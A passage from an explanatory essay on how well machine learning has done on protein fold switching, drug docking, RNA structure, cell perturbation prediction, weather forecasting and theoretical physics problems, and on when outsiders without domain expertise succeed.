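Porter's group has since made use of the memorization. Its method, CF-random, gives AlphaFold 2 very small samples of related sequences, which makes the program more likely to output a second shape learned in training. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (2025) reports that CF-random beat earlier methods on fold switchers. The method should work best for shapes that already have a relative in the archive.

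Newer tests have had mixed results. Felbinger, Carillo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Predictions of Mutation-Induced Fold Switching*, measured how mutations at three positions push a model protein from one fold to the other. Some programs based on AlphaFold 2 predicted the effects at individual positions, but none of the approaches was consistently reliable.

The main obstacle seems to be that there are too few examples. Bryant and Noé think a network would need thousands of proteins with alternative shapes to learn to predict them directly, but they found 244, and only three of those switched folds.

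### Proteins and drugs

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Chemists want to know how the molecule sits in the pocket (its pose) and how tightly it binds (its affinity). Traditional docking programs such as AutoDock Vina take a known protein structure, try many poses and rank them with an approximate formula for the forces involved.

Researchers began to report better docking results from deep-learning programs around 2022. In 2023 Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane at Oxford tested five of these programs with PoseBusters, a set of basic checks on whether bonds have possible lengths, flat rings are flat and atoms overlap. Most of the poses that the best deep-learning program had placed correctly failed at least one check. When the team required poses to be physically possible as well as close to the measured ones, none of the five beat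 the traditional programs. The checks applied domain knowledge missing from the usual measure of success, average distance from the measured pose, which did not penalize impossible molecules.

In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% of molecules in the PoseBusters set within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with about 52% for Vina, even though Vina had received the protein's structure and AlphaFold 3 had not. It still got the handedness of the molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases. These results also did not show whether it could handle molecules and pockets unlike those in its training data.

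Runs N' Poses, a 2025 benchmark from Torsten Schwede's group in Basel, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on 2,600 complexes that experimenters had released after the programs' training cut-off. All four did well on complexes that resembled something in the training data, but their accuracy fell sharply as the resemblance decreased. A release date after the cut-off therefore did not guarantee that a complex was new to the programs.

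Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered the sequence of an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in its pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. ATP should no longer bind preferentially there, but AlphaFold 3 and competing programs still put it in the same place. When the team filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead, the programs remained biased towards the old position, and their predictions sometimes had overlapping atoms. The expected results come from chemical reasoning, not from measurements of the altered proteins, and the programs must always place the molecule somewhere. Even so, a program that had learned why ATP binds would have changed its predictions more.

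The 2024 round of CASP tested the programs blind on real drug-discovery data, using 228 unpublished complexes of four well-known drug targets supplied by the companies Roche and Idorsia. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, which the assessors had run only for comparison, beat every participating group and was far ahead of Vina. Its median error was just over 1 Å. Computational researchers usually count anything under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want about 1 Å. Roughly half of the predictions met that standard.

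The test was relatively easy because the PDB already held structures of these proteins with other molecules bound, but the groups still predicted affinity poorly. The best rankings of compounds had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, which means that about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the groups the measured structures did not help, so knowing the pose is evidently not enough to predict how tightly a molecule binds.

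Traditional methods still helped where evolutionary data were missing. An antibody and its target do not evolve together as two parts of one protein do, so a sequence alignment gives little information about how they fit. The group that did best on these complexes used a physics-based docking program to generate starting positions, then refined them with AlphaFold. Three of the eight targets still scored poorly. For drugs, the most direct remedy is more data. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 complexes in five years.

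### RNA

RNA is a chain like a protein, but it has four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, instead of twenty. Many RNA molecules fold into shapes that matter for their function, and researchers had long predicted these shapes with physical models and expert judgement. When Ahdritz and colleagues wrote their paper on OpenFold, the PDB held 1,664 RNA structures, compared with roughly 132,000 different protein structures in AlphaFold 2's training set. They hoped, based on their results with small training sets, that the design would also work for molecules with little data.

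CASP added RNA in 2022, with 12 targets. According to the Das Lab at Stanford, which helped assess the results, none of the four best groups used deep learning. Two years later there were far more targets, and AlphaFold 3 had come out. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) compared 65 groups in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* and found that the top three all relied on human experts. Vfold came first in CASP's official ranking, *RNA Predictions Analysis*, with a summed z-score of 26.4, followed by GuangzhouRNA-human and KiharaLab with 23.1 each. The best automated entry, Yang-Server, was fourth with 17.6, and the AlphaFold 3 server was sixth.

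For single proteins, the best entry that year was an automated server, although human groups had usually done better in previous decades. For RNA, human groups still did better than servers. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* describes RNA prediction as stuck in a "pre-AlphaFold era".

The winning experts also used deep learning. *Vfold Modeling of RNA Targets in CASP16*, a slide presentation by Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Missouri, describes their approach as physics-based modelling assisted by AlphaFold 3. The team first predicts which nucleotides pair up, then builds a rough three-dimensional model from known fragments and refines it by simulation. It treats agreement with AlphaFold 3 as a good sign. Vfold's advantage was clearest on RNAs with few known relatives, for which a network has little evolutionary data to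 use. This is what one would expect if domain knowledge can partly make up for missing examples.

But expertise helped little without a similar known structure, or template. At least one group got the overall fold right for 21 of the 36 nucleic-acid targets that Kretsch and colleagues assessed individually, and only two of those 21 lacked a template. The notable exception was a long RNA called OLE, which had many known relatives and much published work on its function. Apart from cases like this, the human experts and the networks failed on the same targets.

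Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of RNA structures is the main reason, though they allow that RNA may be inherently harder. The PDB released 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. At that rate, it would take about 70 years to get from 1,664 structures to the 10,000 that were nearly enough for OpenFold in its short training runs.

Predicting RNA structure also seems to be a different problem from predicting protein structure. Groups predicted simple nucleotide pairing well, with or without templates, but did badly on the contacts that hold distant parts of the molecule together, such as an adenine, one of the four nucleotides, tucked into the groove of a helix elsewhere in the chain. Kretsch and colleagues suggest that many of these contacts have no obvious pattern in the sequence and no established evolutionary signal. If so, RNA lacks some of the information that AlphaFold 2's accuracy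 depended on, and a larger archive would solve only part of the problem.

### The RNA contest on Kaggle

In February 2025 the Das Lab and its partners launched an RNA structure prediction competition on Kaggle that anyone could enter. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,700 teams submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on hidden RNAs without internet access. Each program made five predictions per RNA, and only the best counted. The final scores came from 20 RNAs whose structures became available after entries had closed, so nobody could have trained on them.

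The entrants john, odat and Eigen took the top three places. Ten of the final RNAs had also gone to expert groups as blind puzzles, so the entrants can be compared directly with Vfold. The scores are a version of TM-score, and for RNA a score above 0.45 means the fold is roughly right.

| Entrant | Main method | Mean score on the ten shared RNAs |
|---|---|---|
| Vfold | Experts with physics-based models and templates | 0.507 |
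| john | Search for templates | 0.491 |
| Eigen | Retrained open copy of AlphaFold 3 | 0.425 |
| odat | Search for templates | 0.418 |

Most of the differences from Vfold were not statistically significant, but ten RNAs were too few to detect a modest difference. All three entrants clearly beat AlphaFold 3 on the full set of 20.

The winning program, john's, searched the PDB for RNAs with a similar structure and copied their shape, an old method that recent deep-learning programs had largely dropped. For some targets it used a neural network instead, and the organisers later found that it would have scored higher without the network. Eigen used deep learning, but prepared an up-to-date training set and used a computer with enough memory to train on long RNAs.

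The Vfold experts missed one of the templates, for a giant RNA called GOLLD, and scored 0.373. Two papers and an entry in the PDB had already described relatives of GOLLD, but Vfold had not yet updated its template database. The best Kaggle programs found a relative automatically and scored above 0.8.

This is fairly good evidence that outsiders can match specialists. One entrant, the Toyama CE team, apparently came from the medical equipment centre of a Japanese university hospital. It scored 0.712 on a synthetic RNA, against Vfold's 0.495, although Kaggle teams had indirect feedback on that target from the public leaderboard. Other entrants who became co-authors worked for biotechnology companies or for a Chinese firm that makes expressway technology.

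The entrants had a lot of help, however. Specialists had solved the structures and kept them secret, chosen the score, prepared the training data and alignments, and published a simple template search for entrants to build on. Entrants had to predict the position of only one atom per nucleotide. As with Howard's early contests, the result mostly concerns the stage after experts have defined the problem.

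The contest also benefited from a growing archive. A usable template existed for 25% of CASP's RNA targets in 2022, 56% in 2024, and 19 of 20 targets (95%) in the Kaggle final. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that template search would probably have done much worse on RNAs with new folds.

After the contest, the organisers combined the best ideas in a network called RNAPro, which scored 0.640 on the 20 final RNAs, compared with 0.577 for john's entry. Another combined program scored 0.635, but this is probably too high because its developers had used scores on the same 20 RNAs to guide an automated search for the best combination, a form of data leakage. RNAPro's score was also retrospective, and its makers say it needs a new blind test.

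A second Kaggle contest opened in January 2026 with RNA folds that do not occur in nature and assemblies of up to 6,000 nucleotides. CASP released 35 RNA targets in its 2026 round. The team behind Yang-Server published its new program, trRosettaRNA2, in April. Miao (2026), who helps run the RNA-Puzzles blind tests, argues that template search, physical models and neural networks fail on different targets for different reasons. This is a good reason to combine them, and it fits the results of both CASP and Kaggle.

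### How cells respond when a gene is switched off

Biologists can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch a gene off, or turn it up, in thousands of cells and then measure how active every other gene becomes. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make nearly 200 million possible pairs, too many to test. A program that predicted the results of these experiments could help find drug targets. Several groups have trained large neural networks on the gene activity of tens of millions of cells, much as others train language models on text, and then adapted them to predict these results.

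Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested such models against very simple baselines in *Nature Methods* in 2025. Huber and Anders knew this kind of data well, having written some of the standard software for comparing gene activity. The test used data from an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

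One baseline assumed that nothing would change, and another added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B triples it, the additive baseline predicts that doing both will multiply that activity by six. It uses no data from the pairs. All the deep-learning models had larger errors than the additive baseline. They also did no better than the no-change baseline at finding pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum, where a more complex model should be most useful.

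The team then asked the models to predict the effect of genes that nobody had yet perturbed in the training data. The baseline was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of gene activity, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbed gene. G describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, W holds the weights that connect the two lists, and b is each measured gene's average. No deep-learning model consistently beat this linear model, or even the plain average of the training perturbations. When the team put the large models' gene descriptions into the linear model, it did about as well as the large models themselves. The descriptions that helped most came from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. For this task, data on what happens when a gene changes were more useful than data from a much larger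 collection of ordinary cells.

A separate 2025 study by Gerold Csendes and colleagues supports the same conclusion and adds some evidence that domain knowledge helps. Predicting the average of the training examples beat two of the large models. Simple machine-learning models did much better still when given features from biological databases that record what each gene does.

Other researchers replied that the tests were at fault. Most perturbations change only a few genes, and many provoke the same general reaction, so the average response is close to the truth for almost every gene. Predicting the average therefore scores well when all genes count equally. Henry Miller and colleagues, several of them at the company Shift Bioscience, checked each score with a positive control, using half of the cells from an experiment to predict the other half. Some common scores hardly distinguished this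 near-perfect prediction from the average. On scores that did, deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines such as the average. The objection is fair to part of the original test, but beating the average is a low standard for models of this size, and the additive baseline for pairs uses real information about both genes.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025 and explicitly modelled it on CASP. Its scientists switched off 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. The institute gave entrants the results for 150 genes as training data, used another 50 for a public leaderboard, and kept the remaining 100 hidden for the final test. The main prize was $100,000, and more than 1,000 teams took part.

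The score had three parts: how well a model identified the genes that changed, how well its predictions distinguished one perturbation from another, and its average error. Disputes soon arose over the second part, which checked whether a prediction was closer to the true result of its own perturbation than to the results of others. It measured distance by adding up the differences over all genes. Suppose that only two genes are measured. Perturbation A changes them by 4 and 1, perturbation B changes them by 1 and 1, and a model predicts 1.5 and 0 for A. The prediction is 3.5 away from A and 1.5 away from B, so it fails. If the prediction is multiplied by ten, to 15 and 0, it is 12 away from A and 15 away from B, so it passes, although it is now much further from the truth.

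The third part of the score should have penalized such exaggeration, but any result worse than the baseline counted as zero. An entrant whose average error was already worse than the baseline could therefore increase it without losing points. Arc announced the winners in December 2025 and also gave a separate prize for models that did well on a wider range of measures.

The challenge copied CASP's format, but when CASP started, researchers already agreed on what a correct answer looked like. Researchers have not yet agreed on which differences between a cell's predicted and measured responses matter.

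### The four problems compared

| Problem | Data | Clarity of the target | Blind test | Experts involved | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold-switching proteins | Fewer than 100 proteins in the main test set | Two or more correct answers per sequence | Small CASP category for alternative shapes since 2022 | Yes | Mostly poor outside the training data |
| Proteins with drug-like molecules | Tens of thousands of complexes, concentrated on well-studied proteins | Clear for the pose and for affinity | CASP in 2024 | Yes, including drug companies | Good near known complexes, much worse for new ones; affinity poor |
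| RNA | 1,664 structures when OpenFold appeared | Clear | RNA-Puzzles, CASP and Kaggle | Yes, and human-guided groups led in 2022 and 2024 | Often good with a template, mostly poor without |
| Cells with altered genes | Over 100 million cells, but few perturbed genes in most cell types | Disputed | Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 | Yes | Often no better than simple baselines in 2025 |

The data column tracks success best, provided that it counts examples similar to the new case rather than total measurements. The cell models had by far the most measurements, but 1,000 cells with the same gene switched off are closer to one example than to 1,000. The best evidence comes from comparisons within each problem, where the same programs, with the same experts behind them, did well on drug complexes and RNAs that resembled known ones and badly on those that did not.

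How clear the target was explains part of the difference, since progress on cells is hard to measure while scoring is disputed. But RNA lagged even though its target was as clear as that for proteins. All four cases had blind tests and experts, so neither can explain why some went better than others. Both still mattered, because experts did best where data were scarce, as Vfold did on RNAs with few relatives, and the blind tests exposed most of the weaknesses.

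Hassabis's criteria, a clear objective and plenty of data or a good simulator, would have predicted much of this ranking, but they leave out how much new cases differ from the training data. AlphaFold 2 could predict proteins with no similar known structure because it had learned from more than 100,000 structures and could draw on billions of related sequences. None of the other four problems had both resources.

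## Successes by people from outside the field

The RNA contest on Kaggle came close to refuting the strong form of the claim, but only ten molecules allowed a direct comparison with the experts. Two stronger cases are a drug-chemistry contest that machine-learning researchers won in 2012 and the weather models that technology companies have built since 2022. Specialists had prepared the data in both cases, so how far these count as successes by outsiders depends on how much of the specialists' knowledge was already in the data.

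### The Merck contest

Drug companies test thousands of molecules in the laboratory, for example to measure how strongly each one blocks a certain protein, and would like to predict the results from a molecule's structure. In 2012 Merck posted fifteen of its datasets on Kaggle and offered prizes for the best predictions. George Dahl, a doctoral student in Geoffrey Hinton's machine-learning group at the University of Toronto, led the winning team, which included no specialist in drug chemistry.

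The baseline was a random forest, the method that won many of Kaggle's early contests. *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015) reports that the winners improved on it by nearly 17% in R², the share of variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. R² rose from about 0.42 to about 0.49, leaving roughly half of the variation unexplained.

*Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) describes the kind of network behind the result. Earlier networks for this task usually had one small layer, presumably because larger ones would have fitted chance patterns in the data. Dahl's group used much larger networks and limited such overfitting with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. The group also trained one network on several laboratory tests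 at once. If chemists have tried a molecule in only two of the tests, training adjusts only those two outputs, along with the layers that all the tests share. Data from one test can therefore improve the predictions for another. This method uses very little chemistry. It relies on the same laws governing every test, so that what the network learns from one may help with others.

Much more chemistry was already in the data. Each row described a molecule by thousands of numbers called descriptors. One might count how often a nitrogen atom lies exactly four bonds from an oxygen atom. Chemists had developed such descriptors over decades as they learned which structural features tend to matter. All entrants received the same descriptors, so the winners' lead came from machine learning. But Merck had replaced the descriptors' names with meaningless labels, so an entrant who knew chemistry could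 hardly have used that knowledge. The contest showed that people without chemical knowledge can fit a better model to good descriptors, but not whether such knowledge would have improved the model further.

Merck also designed the test. It put molecules it had measured earlier in the training set and later ones in the test set, which imitates real use. When Dahl and colleagues designed their own test for a 2014 study of 19 public datasets, they held back a random quarter of the molecules instead. This test was easier because chemists often make new molecules by altering earlier ones, so a random split can put closely related molecules in both sets, as it does with proteins from the same family.

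Some drug-discovery chemists were sceptical of the contest result, but Merck's scientists later found that deep networks could beat random forests on the company's data. It is less clear how useful the predictions were. In his slides, Merck's Junshui Ma reported correlations between predicted and measured activity ranging from 0.30 to 0.91 for models of this type.

### Pangu-Weather and GraphCast

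Weather forecasting is the larger success. Forecasting centres divide the atmosphere into a grid and use supercomputers to solve the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Researchers usually treat the model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best of this kind. In 2021 a survey of the field concluded that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before AI could beat such models.

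*Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described Pangu-Weather, a model that the Chinese company Huawei had trained on hourly weather data from 1979 to 2017. Forecasting models are usually compared on how well they predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. On five-day forecasts for 2018, Pangu-Weather's typical error was about 30 metres, against 34 for the physical model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across the variables tested, its forecasts were usually as good as those the physical model made 10 to 15 hours closer to the event, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster.

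All six authors worked at Huawei Cloud, and the senior ones were known for their research in computer vision. Drawing on that background, they started from the Swin transformer, an image-recognition network that treats the relation between two neighbouring patches the same way wherever they lie in a picture. That is wrong for a map of the world, because grid cells shrink towards the poles and the weather depends on latitude and height. The team therefore let the network learn separate settings for each band of latitude and height, and joined the left and right edges of the map.

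The team also made a change that was not specific to the Earth. A network that predicts a few hours ahead has to feed its output back in many times to forecast a week ahead, and errors build up at each step. So the team trained four networks, for 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and always used the longest step that fitted. A 56-hour forecast takes five steps: two of 24 hours, one of six and two of one.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) described a similar system from Google and appeared in *Science* the following year. GraphCast passes messages between points spread evenly over the globe, some joined by short links and some by long ones, so that information can cross large distances quickly. Google compared it with HRES, the ECMWF model's single most detailed run, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of them. HRES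 was better mainly in the stratosphere, well above most weather.

GraphCast's 18 authors all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. At least one of them, Stephan Hoyer, had experience in physical science, having worked on fluid equations before turning to weather. Their paper shows that the team had also learned a good deal about forecasting, which it needed more for the comparison with HRES than for the network. Some of the records GraphCast starts from include observations made up to nine hours after the starting time, whereas those for HRES include only three hours. To make the comparison fair, the team used only starting times at which both had the same three hours.

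The GraphCast team also accounted for blurring. When a storm's future position is uncertain, a network can reduce its average error by smearing the storm out. The team therefore smoothed both systems' forecasts as favourably as possible, and GraphCast was still ahead on 88% of the comparisons. Bi and colleagues were less careful about cyclones. They reported that Pangu-Weather tracked 88 storms better than HRES, with a mean error of 120 km against 162 km after three days. But they admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because Pangu-Weather had started from the record compiled after the fact.

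These cases count heavily against the strong claim, especially Pangu-Weather. Its builders gave it a few facts about the globe found in geography textbooks, and it beat a model that meteorologists had been improving for decades. GraphCast is a weaker counterexample because its team evidently had or acquired some specialist knowledge.

### The physics inside the training data

Both systems learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Weather stations, balloons and satellites measure the atmosphere only at certain places and times. To fill the gaps, ECMWF runs its physical model forward a few hours, corrects the result using observations, and repeats the process from the corrected state. This produces a complete grid for every hour. Where there are no observations nearby, the values come largely from the model's equations, so both systems learned partly from a physical model's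 output. Huawei and Google therefore benefited from meteorologists' knowledge of physics, and of each instrument's faults, through the data they downloaded, which came to about 60 terabytes.

A network trained on ERA5 can forecast the weather better than the kind of model used to produce ERA5. A ten-day forecast drifts further from reality each day, but in ERA5 the observations repeatedly correct the model. The network therefore learns how the weather actually developed, including in cases where an uncorrected forecast would have gone wrong.

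Most AI weather models also depend on physics when they run, because they start from an estimate of current conditions made by a physics-based system. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now appearing.

Atmospheric scientists had also built the test. In 2020 they published WeatherBench, a benchmark with agreed data and scores, and Huawei and Google both drew on it when they chose what to measure. Weather has four decades of hourly records and a clear score, so it fits Hassabis's criteria for problems suited to AI at least as well as proteins do.

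### The forecasting centre's own system

ECMWF caught up quickly. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it was testing its own machine-learning system, AIFS, daily by October 2023, ten months after Google posted the GraphCast paper. Baker's laboratory had similarly followed DeepMind with RoseTTAFold. In both fields, specialists could build such a system once outsiders had shown that the approach worked.

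ECMWF added AIFS to its regular service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physical models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 it added an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely weather. On 12 May 2026 it introduced second versions of both and stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models, which it had operated for comparison.

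ECMWF still runs the physical model alongside AIFS, and the AIFS ensemble starts every forecast from the physical model's estimate of current conditions. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the physical model in 2026, it found that the existing AIFS ensemble performed worse from the new starting conditions. It had to retrain the ensemble and switch both systems over on the same day.

### Weather without precedent

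A network trained on past weather might fail in conditions it has not seen, while physical equations hold regardless of what has happened before. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based HRES on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. The team concluded in 2026 that such models have limited ability to extrapolate.

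Other researchers have since disputed the comparison. Suppose that the local record is 40 °C and that ten futures are equally likely, nine with a high of 37 °C and one with 43 °C. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 37.6 °C, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. Anyone who checks only the days that reached 43 °C will find its forecast 5.4 degrees too low. HRES simulates one possible future instead of an average, so it will sometimes forecast a record.

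An ensemble avoids this problem because it can give the record a probability of one in ten. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasts of heat over land during 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For records three days ahead, the better AI system, WeatherNext 2, had a score 24% lower than the physical ensemble. Of the records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

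Wessel and colleagues also compared the AI system with a stronger baseline. Forecasting centres usually correct a model's known biases statistically before issuing a forecast, and doing the same here improved the physical ensemble's score by 14%, which reduces the AI system's lead to about 12%. The corrected ensemble also missed records entirely about as rarely as WeatherNext 2 did.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year. They beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length, regardless of the margin by which the record was broken. For wind records, their advantage shrank at larger margins and in longer forecasts. The ranking of older, single-forecast models could reverse depending on whether the team checked the forecasts against ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. Biegert, Allen and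 colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the same statistical adjustment to each single forecast. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings.

The newest evidence therefore favours the AI systems on temperature. But a local record may not be new to a network whose training data includes hotter days elsewhere. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a harsher test on FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022. They retrained it without any strong tropical cyclones, and it consistently underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed such storms from only one ocean region, it could still forecast them there, having learned from the others. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*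 (2025) reports a similar weakness in Pangu-Weather on storms that change direction abruptly. Both tests used early models, and newer ensembles may do better.

### Contest winners and the distance from their field

Dahl's team and the weather researchers are famous because they succeeded. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied a larger set of attempts on InnoCentive, a website where companies offered prizes for solving scientific problems. The companies' own laboratories had already failed to solve most of these problems. People outside the firms solved 49 of the 166 problems, which came from 26 firms. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, 59 won.

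Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the submitters and received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each respondent rated the problem from 1, inside their own field of expertise, to 7, outside it. After adjusting for who had chosen to enter, the hours spent and other factors, the researchers found that each step away from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Taken literally, this means that moving from 1 to 7 raises the odds by about 21%, which would lift a 12% chance of winning to about 14%. If the 3.3% is instead in percentage points, as is usual for models of this type, the gain would be nearer 20 points.

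The finding also lost statistical significance when the researchers left out 36 people who had worked in teams. Respondents rated their distance after the contest, when the winners knew they had won.

About 65% of the respondents had doctorates, and 72.5% of the winners had built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. People with fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win. The typical successful outsider seems to have been a specialist in another field who recognized a problem they could solve with methods from their own. Jeppesen and Lakhani give the example of a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem with principles of electromagnetism.

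### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues found that papers were less likely to be highly cited when researchers moved far from their earlier work, which seems to be the opposite pattern. They analysed about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020, as well as US patents. They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals a new paper cited with those the researcher had cited before, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). Of the papers closest to the researchers' earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the most distant ones. The penalty appeared in almost every field and has grown over the past five decades.

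Researchers might change direction because their work is already going badly, which would make the move look more harmful than it is. The team therefore also studied moves prompted by outside events. Retractions of other people's papers pushed some scientists out of a line of work, and the Covid-19 pandemic drew many into a new one. Larger moves carried a penalty in these cases too.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but raised other possible explanations, such as changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because a newcomer's good work may go unnoticed when few people in the field know the author.

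The two studies can both be right, because the researchers in them were doing different jobs. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a problem statement of two or three pages, with criteria for success, in terms that people from other fields could understand, so solvers only had to find an answer. A researcher who moves into a new field has to find a question that matters there, learn what others have tried, choose a fair baseline and convince referees, and these are the parts of the work where newcomers are weakest.

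The studies also count failure differently. A contest can work well for the company even though nearly every entrant fails. If 50 outsiders attempt a problem and each has a 2% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Hill and colleagues' average, by contrast, includes the unsuccessful moves, as long as they led to a paper. Outsiders had a further advantage on InnoCentive because the companies' own specialists had already tried most of the problems without success, in some cases for several years, so people with different ideas had more to offer.

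Merck's contest had the same form, and weather forecasting came close to it. The sponsors or the field had fixed what to predict, supplied the data and agreed on how to score predictions, and many teams could try. Some of the people who built the failed tools for detecting Covid-19 in scans in 2020 had instead moved into medicine, assembled their own data and devised their own tests.

### Who writes the AI papers

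Neither study is specifically about machine learning. Several teams have examined who uses it in the sciences, although they mostly measured how far it has spread. Stefano Bianchini, Moritz Müller and Pierre Pelletier traced its adoption through papers from 1980 to 2020. They found that the pioneers were mostly domain scientists who liked exploring new topics and had many computer scientists and experienced AI researchers among their collaborators. This supports both Howard's view that scientists take up the methods themselves and Miolane's emphasis on collaboration. Access to powerful computers mattered in only a few fields, such as chemistry and medicine.

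A 2024 study by Eamon Duede and colleagues examined about 80 million papers in 20 fields. Papers that engaged with AI multiplied about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022 and spread into more of each field's journals, but their content stayed distinct from the rest of the field's research. Publishing in a field's journals evidently does not guarantee that the work becomes part of the field's main research.

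In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, James Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41 million papers had used AI. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers. The AI users' work also concentrated on established topics. AI may not have caused the difference in output, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may both publish more and adopt new tools sooner.

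These studies measure adoption, output and attention. They do not record whether a model beat a fair baseline or worked on new data, so a mixed team's paper with data leakage counts the same as a sound one. They also do not compare teams of specialists, teams of machine-learning researchers and mixed teams on the same problems.

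## General-purpose AI models as a source of domain knowledge

In every project discussed so far, the domain knowledge came from people, either directly or through the datasets, scores and methods they had prepared. Teams can now also get it from a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, including much of the scientific literature. If a model has learned what is in a field's papers, a project might not need anyone who knows the field. That would refute the version of the strong claim that requires the builders to have the knowledge themselves.

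In theoretical physics and mathematics, evidence from 2026 points that way. In sciences that depend on measurements, the evidence is thinner and more mixed.

### Physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas of theoretical physics ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In one problem, for example, a solver has to find a published calculation in a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them.

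The team gave five AI agents the problems without hints. These agents are language models that can also run programs and use other tools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 answers right at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. It still got 46 right without web access, although many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, so it had evidently memorized much of that literature. Progress has been fast. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the models of the time could not solve most of its research-level problems.

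Chandra's team had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time.

Other agents made mistakes that an expert would have spotted. Two used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged in the four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, once took its starting data from a published paper although the problem specified different data. It avoided this mistake when it had no web access. Knowing the literature can therefore mislead a model if it applies a result under conditions where that result does not hold.

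The scores come from a single run of each agent. Chandra and colleagues also cannot rule out data leakage, because some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. A more important limit is that, before the test began, the specialists had already found questions worth asking and turned each into a calculation with one checkable answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such a calculation only late in a project. In their experience, agents that are asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a related, easier one. The team could not quantify these impressions, but it observed that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

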